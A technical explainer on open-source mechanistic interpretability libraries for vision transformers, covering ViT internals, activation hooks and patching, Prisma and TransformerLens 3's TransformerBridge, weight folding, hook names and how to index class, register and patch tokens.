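# Open-source libraries for mechanistic interpretability of vision transformers

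## What a vision transformer computes and what an interpretability library adds

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of square patches, much as a language model processes a sequence of words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), changing the transformer architecture used in modern language models as little as they could.

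Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained network, using its weights and the intermediate values it computes to find out which algorithm it has learned. Doing this with a ViT requires software that loads a pretrained model, gives stable names to locations inside it, and lets the user read or overwrite the values there. Several open-source libraries now provide these functions, and some of the best known grew out of tools for language models.

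### One image through a ViT-B/32

The label B/32 means the "Base" size with patches 32 pixels on a side. An image of height H and width W is split into N = HW/P² patches, where P is the patch side, so a 224 by 224 image gives 49 patches in a seven by seven grid. Each patch holds 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers. A learned linear projection, the same one for every patch, turns those into a vector of 768 numbers. The version in torchvision, PyTorch's library for image models, does the same arithmetic with a convolution whose 32-pixel window moves 32 pixels at a time, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* shows.

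The model then adds a class token (CLS) to the front of the sequence. This vector doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Its starting value is learned in training and is the same for every image, so any information it gains about a particular image comes from the patches. Some later models also add learned register tokens, which don't correspond to patches either. With the class token, the sequence has 50 vectors, and the model adds a learned position embedding to each. These embeddings treat the patches as a one-dimensional sequence, so the model has to learn their two-dimensional arrangement during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tried embeddings with two-dimensional coordinates but found no significant improvement.

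Twelve blocks follow. Each consists of an attention layer and an MLP, a small two-layer network, and each layer adds its output to what was there before. With LN for layer normalisation, a rescaling step, a block takes the vectors z and computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its twelve heads computes, for every token, a set of weights over all 50 tokens that sum to one, then uses these weights to mix information from those tokens. The 50 by 50 table of weights is the head's attention pattern. The MLP works on each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units and then reducing them back to 768.

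In a ViT, every patch can attend to every other patch and to the class token, whereas a language model masks out later words, so information flows only from left to right. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, consider this one of the main differences for interpretability work. A ViT has no equivalent of time, it can be unclear which way information is flowing, and some techniques that rely on word order don't make sense.

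After the twelfth block, the model normalises once more and passes only the class token to a classification head, a linear layer that returns 1,000 scores, or logits, one for each category of the ImageNet dataset. The head does not use the 49 patch vectors, so changing them after the last attention layer has run does not affect the prediction.

Some ViTs are not classifiers. CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so its output can be compared with text. DINO is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images without labels or captions. The middle blocks are much the same in all of these models, but a tool written for a model that outputs 1,000 class scores will not work on a CLIP or DINO encoder without modification.

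### Reading and changing the inside of the model

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares mechanistic interpretability to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code. The paper is about language models, but it notes that the Circuits thread in the journal *Distill* had already tried this on vision models, when no comparable project existed for transformers. The field's early work was therefore on image models, specifically convolutional networks, which are an older design than transformers. Researchers switched to text when they began studying transformers.

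Much of the vocabulary that ViT researchers use comes from that 2021 paper. Its central term is the residual stream, which is the running sum, at each position, of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer takes its input from this sum and adds its result back. Elhage and colleagues think of the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

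The idea carries over to the ViT unchanged because the two equations above consist of additions. The output of an attention layer is itself a sum over its heads. In a ViT-B/32, the final vector of the class token is its starting value plus the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which makes 157 terms, not counting biases. This makes it meaningful to ask how much a single head contributed to the answer "tabby cat". The final normalisation complicates the sum somewhat, since its scaling depends on all the terms together.

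An activation is any intermediate value computed when the model runs, such as a residual stream vector, an attention pattern, or the hidden units of an MLP. A hook point is a named place in the computation where a library can read or replace an activation. An activation cache stores the activations from one run under their hook point names, so a researcher can examine them without running the model again.

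Reading activations shows what information is present at a point in the model, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another run. For example, a researcher can cache the activations from a run on a photograph of a cat, then run the model on a photograph of a dog and insert the cat's activation at one hook point. If the prediction shifts towards "cat", the activation at that point plays a causal role in how the model distinguishes the two.

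Single numbers in the residual stream also rarely mean anything by themselves. The twelve MLPs of a ViT-B/32 have 36,864 hidden units in total, which all write into a stream of 768 dimensions, so the same dimensions have to serve many purposes. To separate these purposes, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large dictionary. They hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise.

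### Why plain PyTorch hooks are awkward

Most of these models run in PyTorch, the standard software framework for neural networks, which already has hooks. PyTorch builds a model out of nested modules, and a forward hook is a function that the user attaches to them. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* attaches a hook to all modules at once. According to its documentation, the hook runs each time a module has computed its output. The hook receives the module, its positional inputs and that output, and can return a modified output.

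Plain hooks are adequate for a single measurement. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, compared them with their own library, NNsight, on one small intervention. They set three hidden units in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to the value 10 while it continued the prompt "The truth is the", which changed an answer like "truth" into one like "lie". Plain hooks needed six lines of code and NNsight needed three. That difference is small, but every further access point needs its own hook, and a hook that the user forgets to remove keeps altering every later run.

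The names are a bigger nuisance because they differ between implementations. Torchvision's ViT labels its first block `encoder_layer_0` and the attention inside it `self_attention`. The ViT code at Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, has separate layers called `query` and `key` for the two vectors whose match determines an attention weight. Minerva, whose ViT code derives from the widely used image library timm, computes queries, keys and values in one fused layer called `qkv`. A hook on that layer returns 2,304 numbers per token in a Base-size model, and the user has to know how to split them into three parts and then into twelve heads. The mathematics is the same in all three, but a script written for one will fail on the others. *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), a paper on a toolkit for inspecting and editing models, notes the same problem with intervention libraries, where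 users must locate an activation before they can modify it and each model implementation and library has its own conventions for doing so.

Hooks also cannot reach values that exist only inside a module, and the important one is the attention pattern. Torchvision's code calls PyTorch's attention module with `need_weights=False`, so the module returns no pattern. An early release also passed the query, key and value as keyword arguments, which forward hooks do not receive by default, so a hook on this layer got an empty input. In Minerva's code, the fast setting runs attention as one fused operation, and the pattern never appears as a separate value. The slow setting computes the pattern and passes it through a dropout module, where a hook can read it. A researcher can therefore get the pattern, but only by reading the particular model's source code and giving up some speed.

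Failures here often produce no error message. Dumas (2025) describes an example in the paper on *nnterp*, a library that gives language models a common set of names. Before version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers package, layers of the Qwen and Llama models returned a tuple (a group of values) containing the activation. From that version on, they returned the activation directly. Code that asked for the first element of the tuple still ran, but it got the first example in the batch instead of the whole batch. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. ViT code that relies on the same package could break in the same way.

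### From Garcon to Prisma

The AI company Anthropic had solved much of this for its own staff by 2021. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described an internal tool that gave each model a set of named "probe points", such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. A researcher could attach a function to a probe point, and when the model ran, the function either saved the value at that point or changed it. The tool took only about 1,000 lines of code on top of the company's existing systems. The team built it for models too large for one machine but came to use it for essentially all its interpretability work, including on models small enough for a notebook, partly because the interface was always the same.

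Neel Nanda, one of its co-authors, then left Anthropic to do independent research and no longer had anything like it. In a note accompanying TransformerLens, Nanda recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" because there was plenty of software for using or training models but very little for studying their internals. Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022 in response, and the project credits Garcon as the inspiration for its core features. The library loads a language model, exposes its activations under uniform names, and lets the user cache, edit or replace any of them. Early versions reimplemented each model in the library's own code, while the current third version wraps the Hugging Face original and covers more than 9,000 language models.

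Sonia Joseph began the counterpart for images, ViT-Prisma, in 2023. *Vision Transformer (ViT) Prisma Library*, which describes an early release, lists activation caching and attention-head visualisation as still "in progress". The release included code for training ViTs and a collection of miniature ones, nicknamed "mice", with one to four layers. The four-layer model chose the right ImageNet category for 33 percent of images, and the version without MLPs did so for 17 percent. These models were built for study, like the toy language models that Anthropic's team had analysed two years before.

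Joseph and Nanda publicly introduced Prisma in 2024, when Joseph was working in Blake Richards's lab at Mila, in Montreal. The library was based on TransformerLens, and its HookedViT class let users avoid PyTorch's own hooks. It supported the standard ViTs from timm, a small version of CLIP and a video transformer. Joseph and Nanda presented it as a way to help vision research catch up with language research, which they said already had its own concepts, papers and community, while work on other kinds of data lagged behind. A 2025 paper on Prisma again attributed the lag partly to limited access to tools and pretrained weights.

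Prisma is one of the libraries that provide a model with hook points whose names stay the same from one ViT to the next. General intervention frameworks such as NNsight work with the original model and let the user access its existing modules. Dictionary-training packages record a ViT's activations and fit sparse autoencoders to them. One of these, saev, is based on code by Joseph Bloom, who is also credited on TransformerLens, and adds a web page for browsing the features. Researchers who don't want to train their own dictionaries can use public collections of trained ones with the models they were trained on.

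## Loading a pretrained vision model: rewriting it or wrapping it

Public ViTs come in many implementations, and a library can provide the same hook points for all of them in two ways. It can implement a single transformer and copy published weights into it, or it can keep the original model and attach an architecture adapter, which maps the model's module names to the library's common ones. Prisma took the first approach, and TransformerLens switched from the first to the second in version 3.

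### Copying weights into HookedViT

HookedViT is Prisma's own implementation of the vision transformer. By 2025 it could load more than 75 image and video models from timm, Hugging Face and OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP with its own trained models. These models all run through Prisma's code, so its developers can put a hook point anywhere, including inside the attention layer.

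To load a model, the library first needs the numbers that fix its shape, such as the patch size, the width, and the count of layers and heads. It builds an empty HookedViT from these. Then it takes the published weights, which come as a dictionary of named arrays, and moves each array to its place. The sources use different names for the same parts:

| Part | timm ViT | OpenCLIP image encoder | Hugging Face CLIP |
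|---|---|---|---|
| Patch projection | `patch_embed.proj` | `conv1` | `patch_embedding` |
| Class token | `cls_token` | `class_embedding` | `class_embedding` |
| Normalisation before the first block | none | `ln_pre` | `pre_layrnorm` (sic) |
| Blocks | `blocks` | `transformer.resblocks` | `encoder.layers` |
| Queries, keys, values | one layer, `qkv` | one array, `in_proj_weight` | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |
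| Final normalisation | `norm` | `ln_post` | `post_layernorm` |

Most of this is renaming, but the loader also has to split the attention weights. In a ViT-B/32 from timm, the `qkv` layer has a 2,304 × 768 weight matrix. The first 768 rows produce the queries, the next 768 the keys and the last 768 the values. Within each group, each head has 64 consecutive rows. The loader splits the matrix into the three groups and each group into twelve heads, then transposes the pieces because PyTorch's linear layers store their weights with the outputs first. This gives three arrays of shape 12 × 768 × 64, with one slice per head. The output projection becomes twelve slices of 64 × 768.

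TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* gives the first of these rearrangements as `(n h) m -> n m h`, where n is the number of heads, h is the dimension of each head, and m is the width of the residual stream. With the weights in this form, a researcher can multiply one head's value slice by its output slice to get the linear map that the head applies to the information it moves between tokens.

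A loader that splits a combined query, key and value matrix has to follow the order in which the model stores the rows. timm puts all the query rows first, while BLOOM, a language model, keeps each head's query, key and value rows together. If a loader splits a timm matrix in BLOOM's order, the resulting arrays have the right shape but the wrong numbers, and the model runs without an error.

Other differences don't appear in the array shapes. CLIP encoders normalise the sequence once more after adding the position embeddings and before the first block, so a class that serves both CLIP and plain ViTs needs an option to turn this step on. OpenAI's original CLIP models use an approximation to the usual activation function in their MLPs that takes less compute, while many models trained with OpenCLIP use the exact function. The small constant that prevents division by zero in layer normalisation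 also varies between implementations. The loader has to set each of these correctly for each model.

Users can check a converted model by giving it and the original the same image and comparing their outputs. The comparison needs a tolerance because the two models add numbers in different orders, which makes their outputs differ slightly. Comparing only class scores isn't enough, since a mistake that affects only the patch tokens in the last MLP doesn't change those scores. Anyone who plans to study the patch tokens should also compare the residual stream after every block. None of these comparisons can catch bad preprocessing. Different ViTs need pixel values on different scales, and if both models receive the same badly scaled image, they will produce the same bad output.

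### Folding and centring the weights

After loading the weights, a library can rearrange them to make the model's internals easier to read. TransformerLens did this by default before version 3. The algebra is the same for text and images, so the rearrangement also works for ViTs, with some exceptions.

The layer normalisation before each attention layer and MLP subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned vector γ and adds a learned vector β. Let x̂ be the vector after the subtraction and division. A linear layer with weights W and bias b that comes next computes

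W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The right-hand side is just another linear layer applied to x̂. The loader can therefore store W diag(γ) as the weights and Wβ + b as the bias, and drop γ and β from the normalisation. This is called folding, and it preserves the output apart from rounding.

Centring works because normalisation subtracts the mean. If a head adds the same number to all 768 entries of the residual stream, the next normalisation removes it. The loader can therefore subtract the mean from everything a layer writes to the stream without affecting later layers. After folding and centring, the score for "tabby cat" is, up to a constant, a sum of dot products between each layer's or head's contribution and one fixed direction, all divided by the same standard deviation. TransformerLens' migration guide gives this kind of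 attribution as an example of code that may depend on processed weights.

The old defaults also centred the unembedding, the final layer that produces the logits. In an image classifier, the equivalent step subtracts the same number from all 1,000 logits. This changes the logits but not the probabilities, so a parity test has to compare probabilities. The step would be a mistake on a CLIP encoder, because subtracting the same number from every coordinate changes the output vector's direction and therefore its similarity to each caption.

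Folding has exceptions in vision models too. The output of CLIP's extra normalisation enters the residual stream without passing through a linear layer that could absorb γ and β, so the loader has to keep them. The same applies to a DINO encoder's final normalisation if the user takes its output as the image's features. DINOv2 multiplies each layer's output by a learned vector before adding it to the stream, so centring only works if the loader applies that multiplication first.

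The TransformerLens commit log records several similar cases in language models. In the Ettin decoders, the first attention layer reads the residual stream without normalisation, so its mean matters, and the developers therefore turned off both folding and centring. They also turned off folding for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, which store γ minus one instead of γ.

Processing can change the result of an experiment even when it preserves the model's output. For example, each head adds a learned vector, the value bias, to the values it mixes. Attention weights sum to one, so this bias contributes the same vector at every token for every image, and the loader can move it into the layer's output bias without changing the output. If a researcher then ablates the head by setting its mixed values to zero, this removes the value bias from the raw model but not from the processed one, where it is now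 part of the output bias. Replacing the head's values with their average instead of zero gives the same result in both models. Researchers who use someone else's sparse autoencoder also need to match the processing, since the autoencoder learned from activations in one form and will reconstruct the other less well.

### TransformerBridge keeps the original model

Jonah Larson became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) describes adding new models as the biggest pain point of the first two versions, because every architecture took significant work to fit into the shared transformer and any difference from the Hugging Face version could hide a bug. Support therefore lagged behind the models that people wanted to study.

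For example, the log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* records a port of the OLMo family that builds on two earlier attempts. The contributors added a missing normalisation of queries and keys, corrected the type of normalisation in one variant, and found that OLMo 2 normalises after each layer, not before it.

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, made TransformerBridge the recommended way to load a model, in place of the shared transformer. It supported 48 architectures at release, compared with roughly two dozen model families at the time of version 2.0. The old loader still works but is due for removal in the next major version.

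Loading now starts with the original Hugging Face model, code and weights included. The bridge looks up the adapter for that architecture. An adapter has three parts:

1. settings, such as the type of normalisation and of position embedding;
2. a map from common names to the model's own modules, so that `q` inside `attn` points to `q_proj` in a Llama model;
3. rules for reshaping the weights, including the split by head described above.

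The bridge then wraps each module in the map, adding a hook point at its input and another at its output. The original module still does the calculation. The interface is much the same as before. The attention weights still appear as `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O` with one slice per head, and caching works as it did. The weights keep their raw values unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, which applies the old folding and centring.

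Many adapters switch the original model to its slower "eager" attention to expose attention patterns. Some of the bridge's wrappers also recompute attention in TransformerLens' own code, so the new design still contains some rewriting, which caused some of its worst errors. For Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, the recomputed attention rotated the wrong pairs of numbers when encoding word positions, and the logits were off by up to 13.6. The developers found and fixed this error when they added the model.

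Another bug, which affected the wrappers in general, left them in training mode after the user had switched the model to evaluation. Any model with dropout (the random deletion of values during training) therefore gave different outputs from one run to the next. The bug was found only because a small test model happened to have dropout turned on.

TransformerLens catches most such errors with a tool that runs the bridge and the original side by side. The *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* asks contributors to run it on up to five of the smallest models in a family. The comparison has four phases, each with a score and a pass mark. But the guide's command includes an option that skips comparison with the old loader, which also skipped the only tests that turned on compatibility mode. As a result, the code model StarCoder2 scored 100 in three phases even though its processed weights were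 wrong. A later review found the error, which shifted log-probabilities by 0.03, and the fix reduced the shift to less than a millionth.

### Vision models in TransformerBridge

At release, the bridge could load some vision encoders, but only as parts of larger models. Its components include wrappers for the CLIP and SigLIP encoders inside vision-language models such as LLaVA and Gemma 3. As documented in June 2026, the function that sorts models by type in TransformerLens' `transformer_lens.utilities.architectures` module had no category for a standalone ViT image classifier. Its five categories were encoder-decoder, masked language model, multimodal, audio, and ordinary left-to-right language model. The audio category included encoders such as HuBERT, which don't produce text either.

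Support for standalone ViTs arrived over the summer. In a commit log entry from around August 2026, preserved in a mirror on the code-hosting site GitCode, the developers reported that they "verified a few models for ViT and AST" and improved the testing of ViTs. AST is the audio spectrogram transformer, which processes a picture of a sound's frequencies over time in patches, as a ViT would. The entry doesn't include model names or scores. It is good evidence that the bridge can load some ViTs, but not that it handles DINO, models with register tokens, or CLIP's image encoder on its own.

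The existing tests also don't transfer well to images. One of the four phases scores the quality of generated text, as does a column in the public table of TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*, and neither score is meaningful for a classifier. The checks on individual components skipped the vision encoders of multimodal models because the test inputs had the shape of text. When the developers added Microsoft's Florence-2, they found that vision encoders that returned their output in a certain container type failed when run on an image. After they fixed this, Florence-2 passed a separate multimodal test and correctly described a red square.

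TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* explains how to add an unsupported ViT by writing an adapter in a separate package and registering it, without changing the library. The registered name has to match the architecture name in the model's Hugging Face configuration.

### Choosing between the two designs

Wrapping preserves the original model's outputs better than rewriting does. Where the bridge leaves a calculation to the original module, the result is the same, and for many models the logged difference in logits is exactly zero. Developers have to make a rewritten model match the original separately for each architecture, and a mistake anywhere in the forward pass can break the match. The advantage of wrapping shrinks when the wrapper recomputes attention or the user turns on compatibility mode. For Google's VaultGemma, compatibility mode changed the logits by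 9.6 even with every weight-processing step disabled, and the developers excluded the model from that phase of testing.

Prisma covers vision models better than TransformerLens does. TransformerLens lists far more models in total, but nearly all of them process text, and its standard loader expects a Hugging Face model. Prisma reads timm and OpenCLIP weights directly and includes video transformers. The TransformerLens bridge was originally meant to load a wider range of models. Its Manifund page, *transformerlens bridge funding*, described a system that would load any PyTorch module, whether or not it was on Hugging Face, after the user configured one file. Such a bridge could load timm models without changes to them.

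Rewriting and wrapping can both offer the same weights in the same shapes if the model is regular enough. Laguna, a language model for coding, has different numbers of heads in different layers, so TransformerLens doesn't provide the usual per-head reshaping for it. A rewritten transformer would need new code just to run such a model. Rewriting does make it more convenient to change the architecture itself, not just the activations, because there is only one forward pass to read and edit.

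The designs differ most in upkeep, as newer ViTs show. DINOv3, Meta's 2025 successor to DINOv2, encodes patch positions by rotating the queries and keys instead of adding a learned vector to each patch. According to Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, even timm had to write a new rotation component to match the original. A library with its own transformer has to write that component again. An adapter can leave the rotation to the original model, but if it recomputes attention, it has to get the rotation right too, as the ERNIE bug showed.

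Wrapping ties a library to code that other people keep changing. After Hugging Face released version 5 of its transformers package, TransformerLens had to adapt to new settings for position rotation and new output shapes in some models, and a later release changed layer names again. A HookedViT with its weights already converted avoids most of these problems because it no longer runs the original code.

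Adapters also take less work to write than they used to. Larson announced plans for a tool that uses Anthropic's model Claude to draft an adapter from a model's Hugging Face name. A few months later, a single merge added more than forty architectures, with Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author. Testing is now the slower part. The published FlexOlmo models were too big for the developers' machine, so they checked a tiny copy with random weights and listed the real models as unverified. Most ViTs are small enough to avoid this problem. A ViT-B/32 has about 88 million parameters, so anyone with a laptop can compare a loaded copy with the original before relying on it.

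## Hook names and the positions of class, patch and register tokens

A researcher reads one vector from a loaded model by giving a hook name and a token index. Prisma took its hook names from TransformerLens, so names work much the same way for images as for text. The index needs more care because it depends on the image size and on which tokens the model puts in the sequence besides patches, and a wrong index still returns a plausible vector of 768 numbers.

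### Names and shapes inside a block

A name like `blocks.11.attn.hook_z` gives the block, the layer inside it and the value. Block numbering starts at zero, so block 11 is the last one in a ViT-B/32. The table omits the `blocks.11.` prefix. The shapes are for one 224 by 224 image, and a batch of images adds a leading dimension.

| Value | Prisma and older TransformerLens | TransformerLens 3 | Shape in ViT-B/32 |
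|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream before the block | `hook_resid_pre` | `hook_in` | 50 × 768 |
| Queries | `attn.hook_q` | `attn.q.hook_out` | 50 × 12 × 64 |
| Keys | `attn.hook_k` | `attn.k.hook_out` | 50 × 12 × 64 |
| Values | `attn.hook_v` | `attn.v.hook_out` | 50 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention scores | `attn.hook_attn_scores` | unchanged | 12 × 50 × 50 |
| Attention pattern | `attn.hook_pattern` | unchanged | 12 × 50 × 50 |
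| Per-head output, z | `attn.hook_z` | `attn.o.hook_in` | 50 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention output | `hook_attn_out` | `attn.hook_out` | 50 × 768 |
| Residual stream between attention and MLP | `hook_resid_mid` | `ln2.hook_in` | 50 × 768 |
| MLP hidden units before the activation function | `mlp.hook_pre` | `mlp.in.hook_out` | 50 × 3,072 |
| MLP hidden units after it | `mlp.hook_post` | `mlp.out.hook_in` | 50 × 3,072 |
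| MLP output | `hook_mlp_out` | `mlp.hook_out` | 50 × 768 |
| Residual stream after the block | `hook_resid_post` | `hook_out` | 50 × 768 |

The residual stream after one block is the same array as the stream before the next, so `blocks.4.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` hold identical numbers.

The attention scores measure how well each query matches each key, and a softmax then turns them into the attention pattern. In both arrays, rows correspond to the tokens that receive information and columns to the tokens that supply it. Joseph observes in the post that introduced Prisma that the scores are sometimes easier to interpret by eye than the pattern, and leaves the relation between the two as an open problem.

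The array z holds each head's output before the output projection combines the heads, so a researcher can edit one head at one token. Joseph's patching experiment on a cat and a dog replaces z for head 4 of layer 11 at the class token only. The class token is at position 0 of `blocks.11.attn.hook_z`, and the edit changes 64 of the array's 38,400 numbers.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* sets out the newer names. The bridge puts `hook_in` at each module's input and `hook_out` at its output, so z becomes the input of `o`, the output projection. The old names still work as aliases. Larson expects the aliases to last through version 3 but lists their removal as a candidate for version 4. Prisma's published dictionaries have the old names in their titles, such as one on Hugging Face for `layer-11-hook_resid_post`, so people who use both libraries will need to translate between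 the old and new names for some time.

The renaming has also left a contradiction in the documentation. *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` as the new name for both `hook_attn_out` and `hook_resid_mid`, but `hook_resid_mid` is `hook_attn_out` plus the residual stream that entered the block. The alias table in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* correctly maps `hook_resid_mid` to `ln2.hook_in`, the input of the normalisation before the MLP. Both arrays have the shape 50 × 768, so a script that used the wrong name would run without an error.

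Another old name, `attn.hook_result`, has changed meaning. It used to hold each head's contribution to the residual stream separately, in an array that would be 50 × 12 × 768 here. TransformerLens now documents it as an array without a head dimension. The user can get one head's contribution by multiplying that head's z by its slice of `W_O`.

Some hook points don't fire. The largest DINOv2 model uses gated MLPs, which multiply two sets of hidden units together. Outside compatibility mode, TransformerLens runs a gated MLP in one step, so only the hooks at its input and output fire.

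### Hooks for image embeddings

In a language model, the embedding layer looks up a vector for each word, and `embed.hook_in` holds the word's ID number. Images have no such IDs. Prisma's `hook_embed` holds the output of the patch projection, which has 49 rows in a ViT-B/32 because the class token has not been added yet. `hook_pos_embed` has 50 rows. Prisma adds `hook_full_embed` for the sum of the two, including the class token, and `hook_ln_pre` for the output of CLIP's extra normalisation.

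TransformerLens 3 has a separate set of hook names for the vision tower, the image encoder inside a vision-language model. `hook_vision_embed` and `hook_vision_out` mark the start and end of the tower. `hook_vision_proj_in` and `hook_vision_proj_out` come before and after the projector, which converts image vectors to the width of the language model.

The location of `hook_vision_embed` depends on the model. For CLIP and SigLIP towers it points to the whole embedding module, whose output includes position embeddings and, in CLIP, the class token. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5 it points to the patch projection alone, before the model adds position information. Comparing this hook's output between Qwen3.5 and a CLIP or SigLIP tower would therefore mix up differences between the models with the difference in where the library reads them.

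TransformerLens also gives a CLIP, SigLIP or Qwen3.5 vision block only six block-level aliases (old-style hook names), compared with nine for an ordinary language block. `hook_resid_mid` is one of the missing aliases, but the user can compute its value by adding `hook_attn_out` to `hook_resid_pre`.

### From a place in the image to an index

A ViT-B/32 puts the class token at index 0 and then lists the patches row by row from the top left. With rows and columns counted from zero, the patch at row r and column c has the index

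1 + 7r + c

Row 3, column 4 is therefore at 1 + 21 + 4 = 26. This patch covers pixel rows 96 to 127 and pixel columns 128 to 159. Subtracting one from 26 and dividing the result by seven gives the row as the quotient, 3, and the column as the remainder, 4.

The same index applies at every hook point with 50 rows. The attention pattern uses it for both rows and columns, so the entry at row 0 and column 26 is the class token's attention weight on this patch.

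In other models that list patches row by row, the patch at row r and column c is at position p + Wr + c, where p is the number of tokens before the first patch and W is the number of patches across the image. The table applies this formula to the patch at row 3, column 4, except in its last row, where the order is different. For the video models, t counts time steps.

| Model and input | Sequence | Index | Row 3, column 4 |
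|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 224 pixels | class token, 49 patches | 1 + 7r + c | 26 |
| ViT-B/32, 384 pixels | class token, 144 patches | 1 + 12r + c | 41 |
| ViT-B/16, 224 pixels | class token, 196 patches | 1 + 14r + c | 47 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 224 pixels | class token, 256 patches | 1 + 16r + c | 53 |
| DeiT-B/16 with distillation, 224 pixels | class token, distillation token, 196 patches | 2 + 14r + c | 48 |
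| DINOv2 with registers, 224 pixels | class token, 4 registers, 256 patches | 5 + 16r + c | 57 |
| SigLIP B/16, 224 pixels | 196 patches | 14r + c | 46 |
| ViViT-B, 32 frames | class token, 3,136 tubelets | 1 + 196t + 14r + c | 47 + 196t |
| V-JEPA L/16, 16 frames | 1,568 tubelets | 196t + 14r + c | 46 + 196t |
| Qwen3.5, 256 pixels | 256 patches in blocks of four | see below | 42 |

### Registers in DINOv2

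Researchers at Meta introduced register tokens after finding that large ViTs overwrite some background patches with information about the whole image. Registers are extra tokens where the model can store that information instead. DINOv2 has versions with and without registers, so the position of the first patch token depends on the version.

The version of DINOv2 with registers has four register tokens between the class token and the patch tokens. Its patches are 14 pixels wide, so a 224 by 224 pixel image gives a 16 by 16 grid and a sequence of 1 + 4 + 256 = 261 tokens. Counting from zero, the patch at row 3, column 4 is at position 5 + (3 × 16) + 4 = 57.

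A user who forgets the registers computes the index of the patch at row 3, column 4 as 1 + 48 + 4 = 53. Index 53 holds patch number 48 (row 3, column 0), which is at the left edge of the image, 56 pixels from the intended patch. For a patch in one of the first four columns, the error wraps around to the row above, so row 3, column 1 becomes row 2, column 13. In the top row, the indices computed for the first four patches are those of the registers.

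If the user removes the class token but not the four registers, and tries to arrange the remaining 260 vectors in a 16 by 16 grid, PyTorch raises an error because the grid holds only 256. Keeping only the first 256 vectors avoids the error, but it puts the four registers in the top left corner of the heat map and shifts everything else four places to the right.

With registers, the sequence also has more tokens than position embeddings. DINOv2 adds position embeddings before it inserts the registers, so at 224 pixels it has 257 position vectors for a sequence of 261 tokens.

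Even the right index identifies only the part of the image a token started from. After several blocks of attention, the vector at that position can hold information from anywhere in the image. Joseph lists as an open question why patches in CLIP's upper layers store global information, and suggests adding registers to a ViT to see how its patch-level predictions change.

### Encoders without a class token

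SigLIP, Google's successor to CLIP, has no class token. It pools the patches at the end with an attention layer whose query is a learned vector outside the sequence. Index 0 is therefore the top left patch, and a script that uses it as a summary of the image would get only that patch. The class-token formula would return the patch to the right of the intended one, or the first patch of the next row if the intended patch is at the right edge. This error is easy to miss in a heat map because neighbouring patches often look alike.

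The output of TransformerLens's CLIP tower has one row per patch plus one for the class token, although the library describes the outputs of both its CLIP and SigLIP towers as having one row per patch. LLaVA-1.5, which uses a 336-pixel CLIP encoder, removes the class token before the projector. This reduces the tower's 577 tokens to 576 and lowers each patch's index by one.

### Image size and patch size

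The number of columns W is the image width divided by the patch width, so the same index refers to different positions at different resolutions. Index 26 of a ViT-B/32 is row 3, column 4 at 224 pixels but row 2, column 1 at 384 pixels. The formula uses only the number of columns, even when the image is not square. When the division leaves a remainder, the convolution usually drops the pixels at the edge. A SigLIP model with 14-pixel patches and 384-pixel images has 27 columns and ignores the last six pixels of each row.

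To run a ViT at a new resolution, the code interpolates the learned position embeddings to fit the new grid, and it must leave out the class token's embedding. A DINO encoder on Hugging Face does this by separating the entry at index 0 from the rest. In the ViT code of AImageLab, a computer vision group in Modena, the resizing function has a `num_prefix_tokens` argument for the same purpose, which defaults to 1. If the position table also contained entries for registers, the function would by default treat them as part of the grid.

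### Tubelets in video models

ViViT and V-JEPA cut a video into tubelets, blocks that span a square of pixels over several frames. With tubelets of two frames and 16 by 16 pixels, ViViT turns 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels into 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tokens and adds a class token. V-JEPA has no class token and usually takes 16 frames, which makes 1,568 tokens.

Both models list all 196 tubelets of one time step before moving to the next. Counting from zero, frames 10 and 11 make up time step 5. The tubelet at row 3, column 4 of that step has index 1 + 980 + 42 + 4 = 1,027 in ViViT and 1,026 in V-JEPA. Frame 10 has no index of its own because the first layer has already combined it with frame 11.

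### Merged patches in vision-language encoders

Many recent vision-language models merge patches to shorten the language model's input sequence. Gemma 3's encoder divides an 896-pixel image into 64 rows and 64 columns of patches. Its projector then averages each 4 by 4 square, so 4,096 patch vectors become 256. The patch at row 30, column 41 has index 1,961 in the encoder. After the projector, it contributes to the token at row 7, column 10, whose index is 16 × 7 + 10 = 122. A researcher can change that patch's vector alone before the merge, but afterwards a single vector combines it with fifteen other patches.

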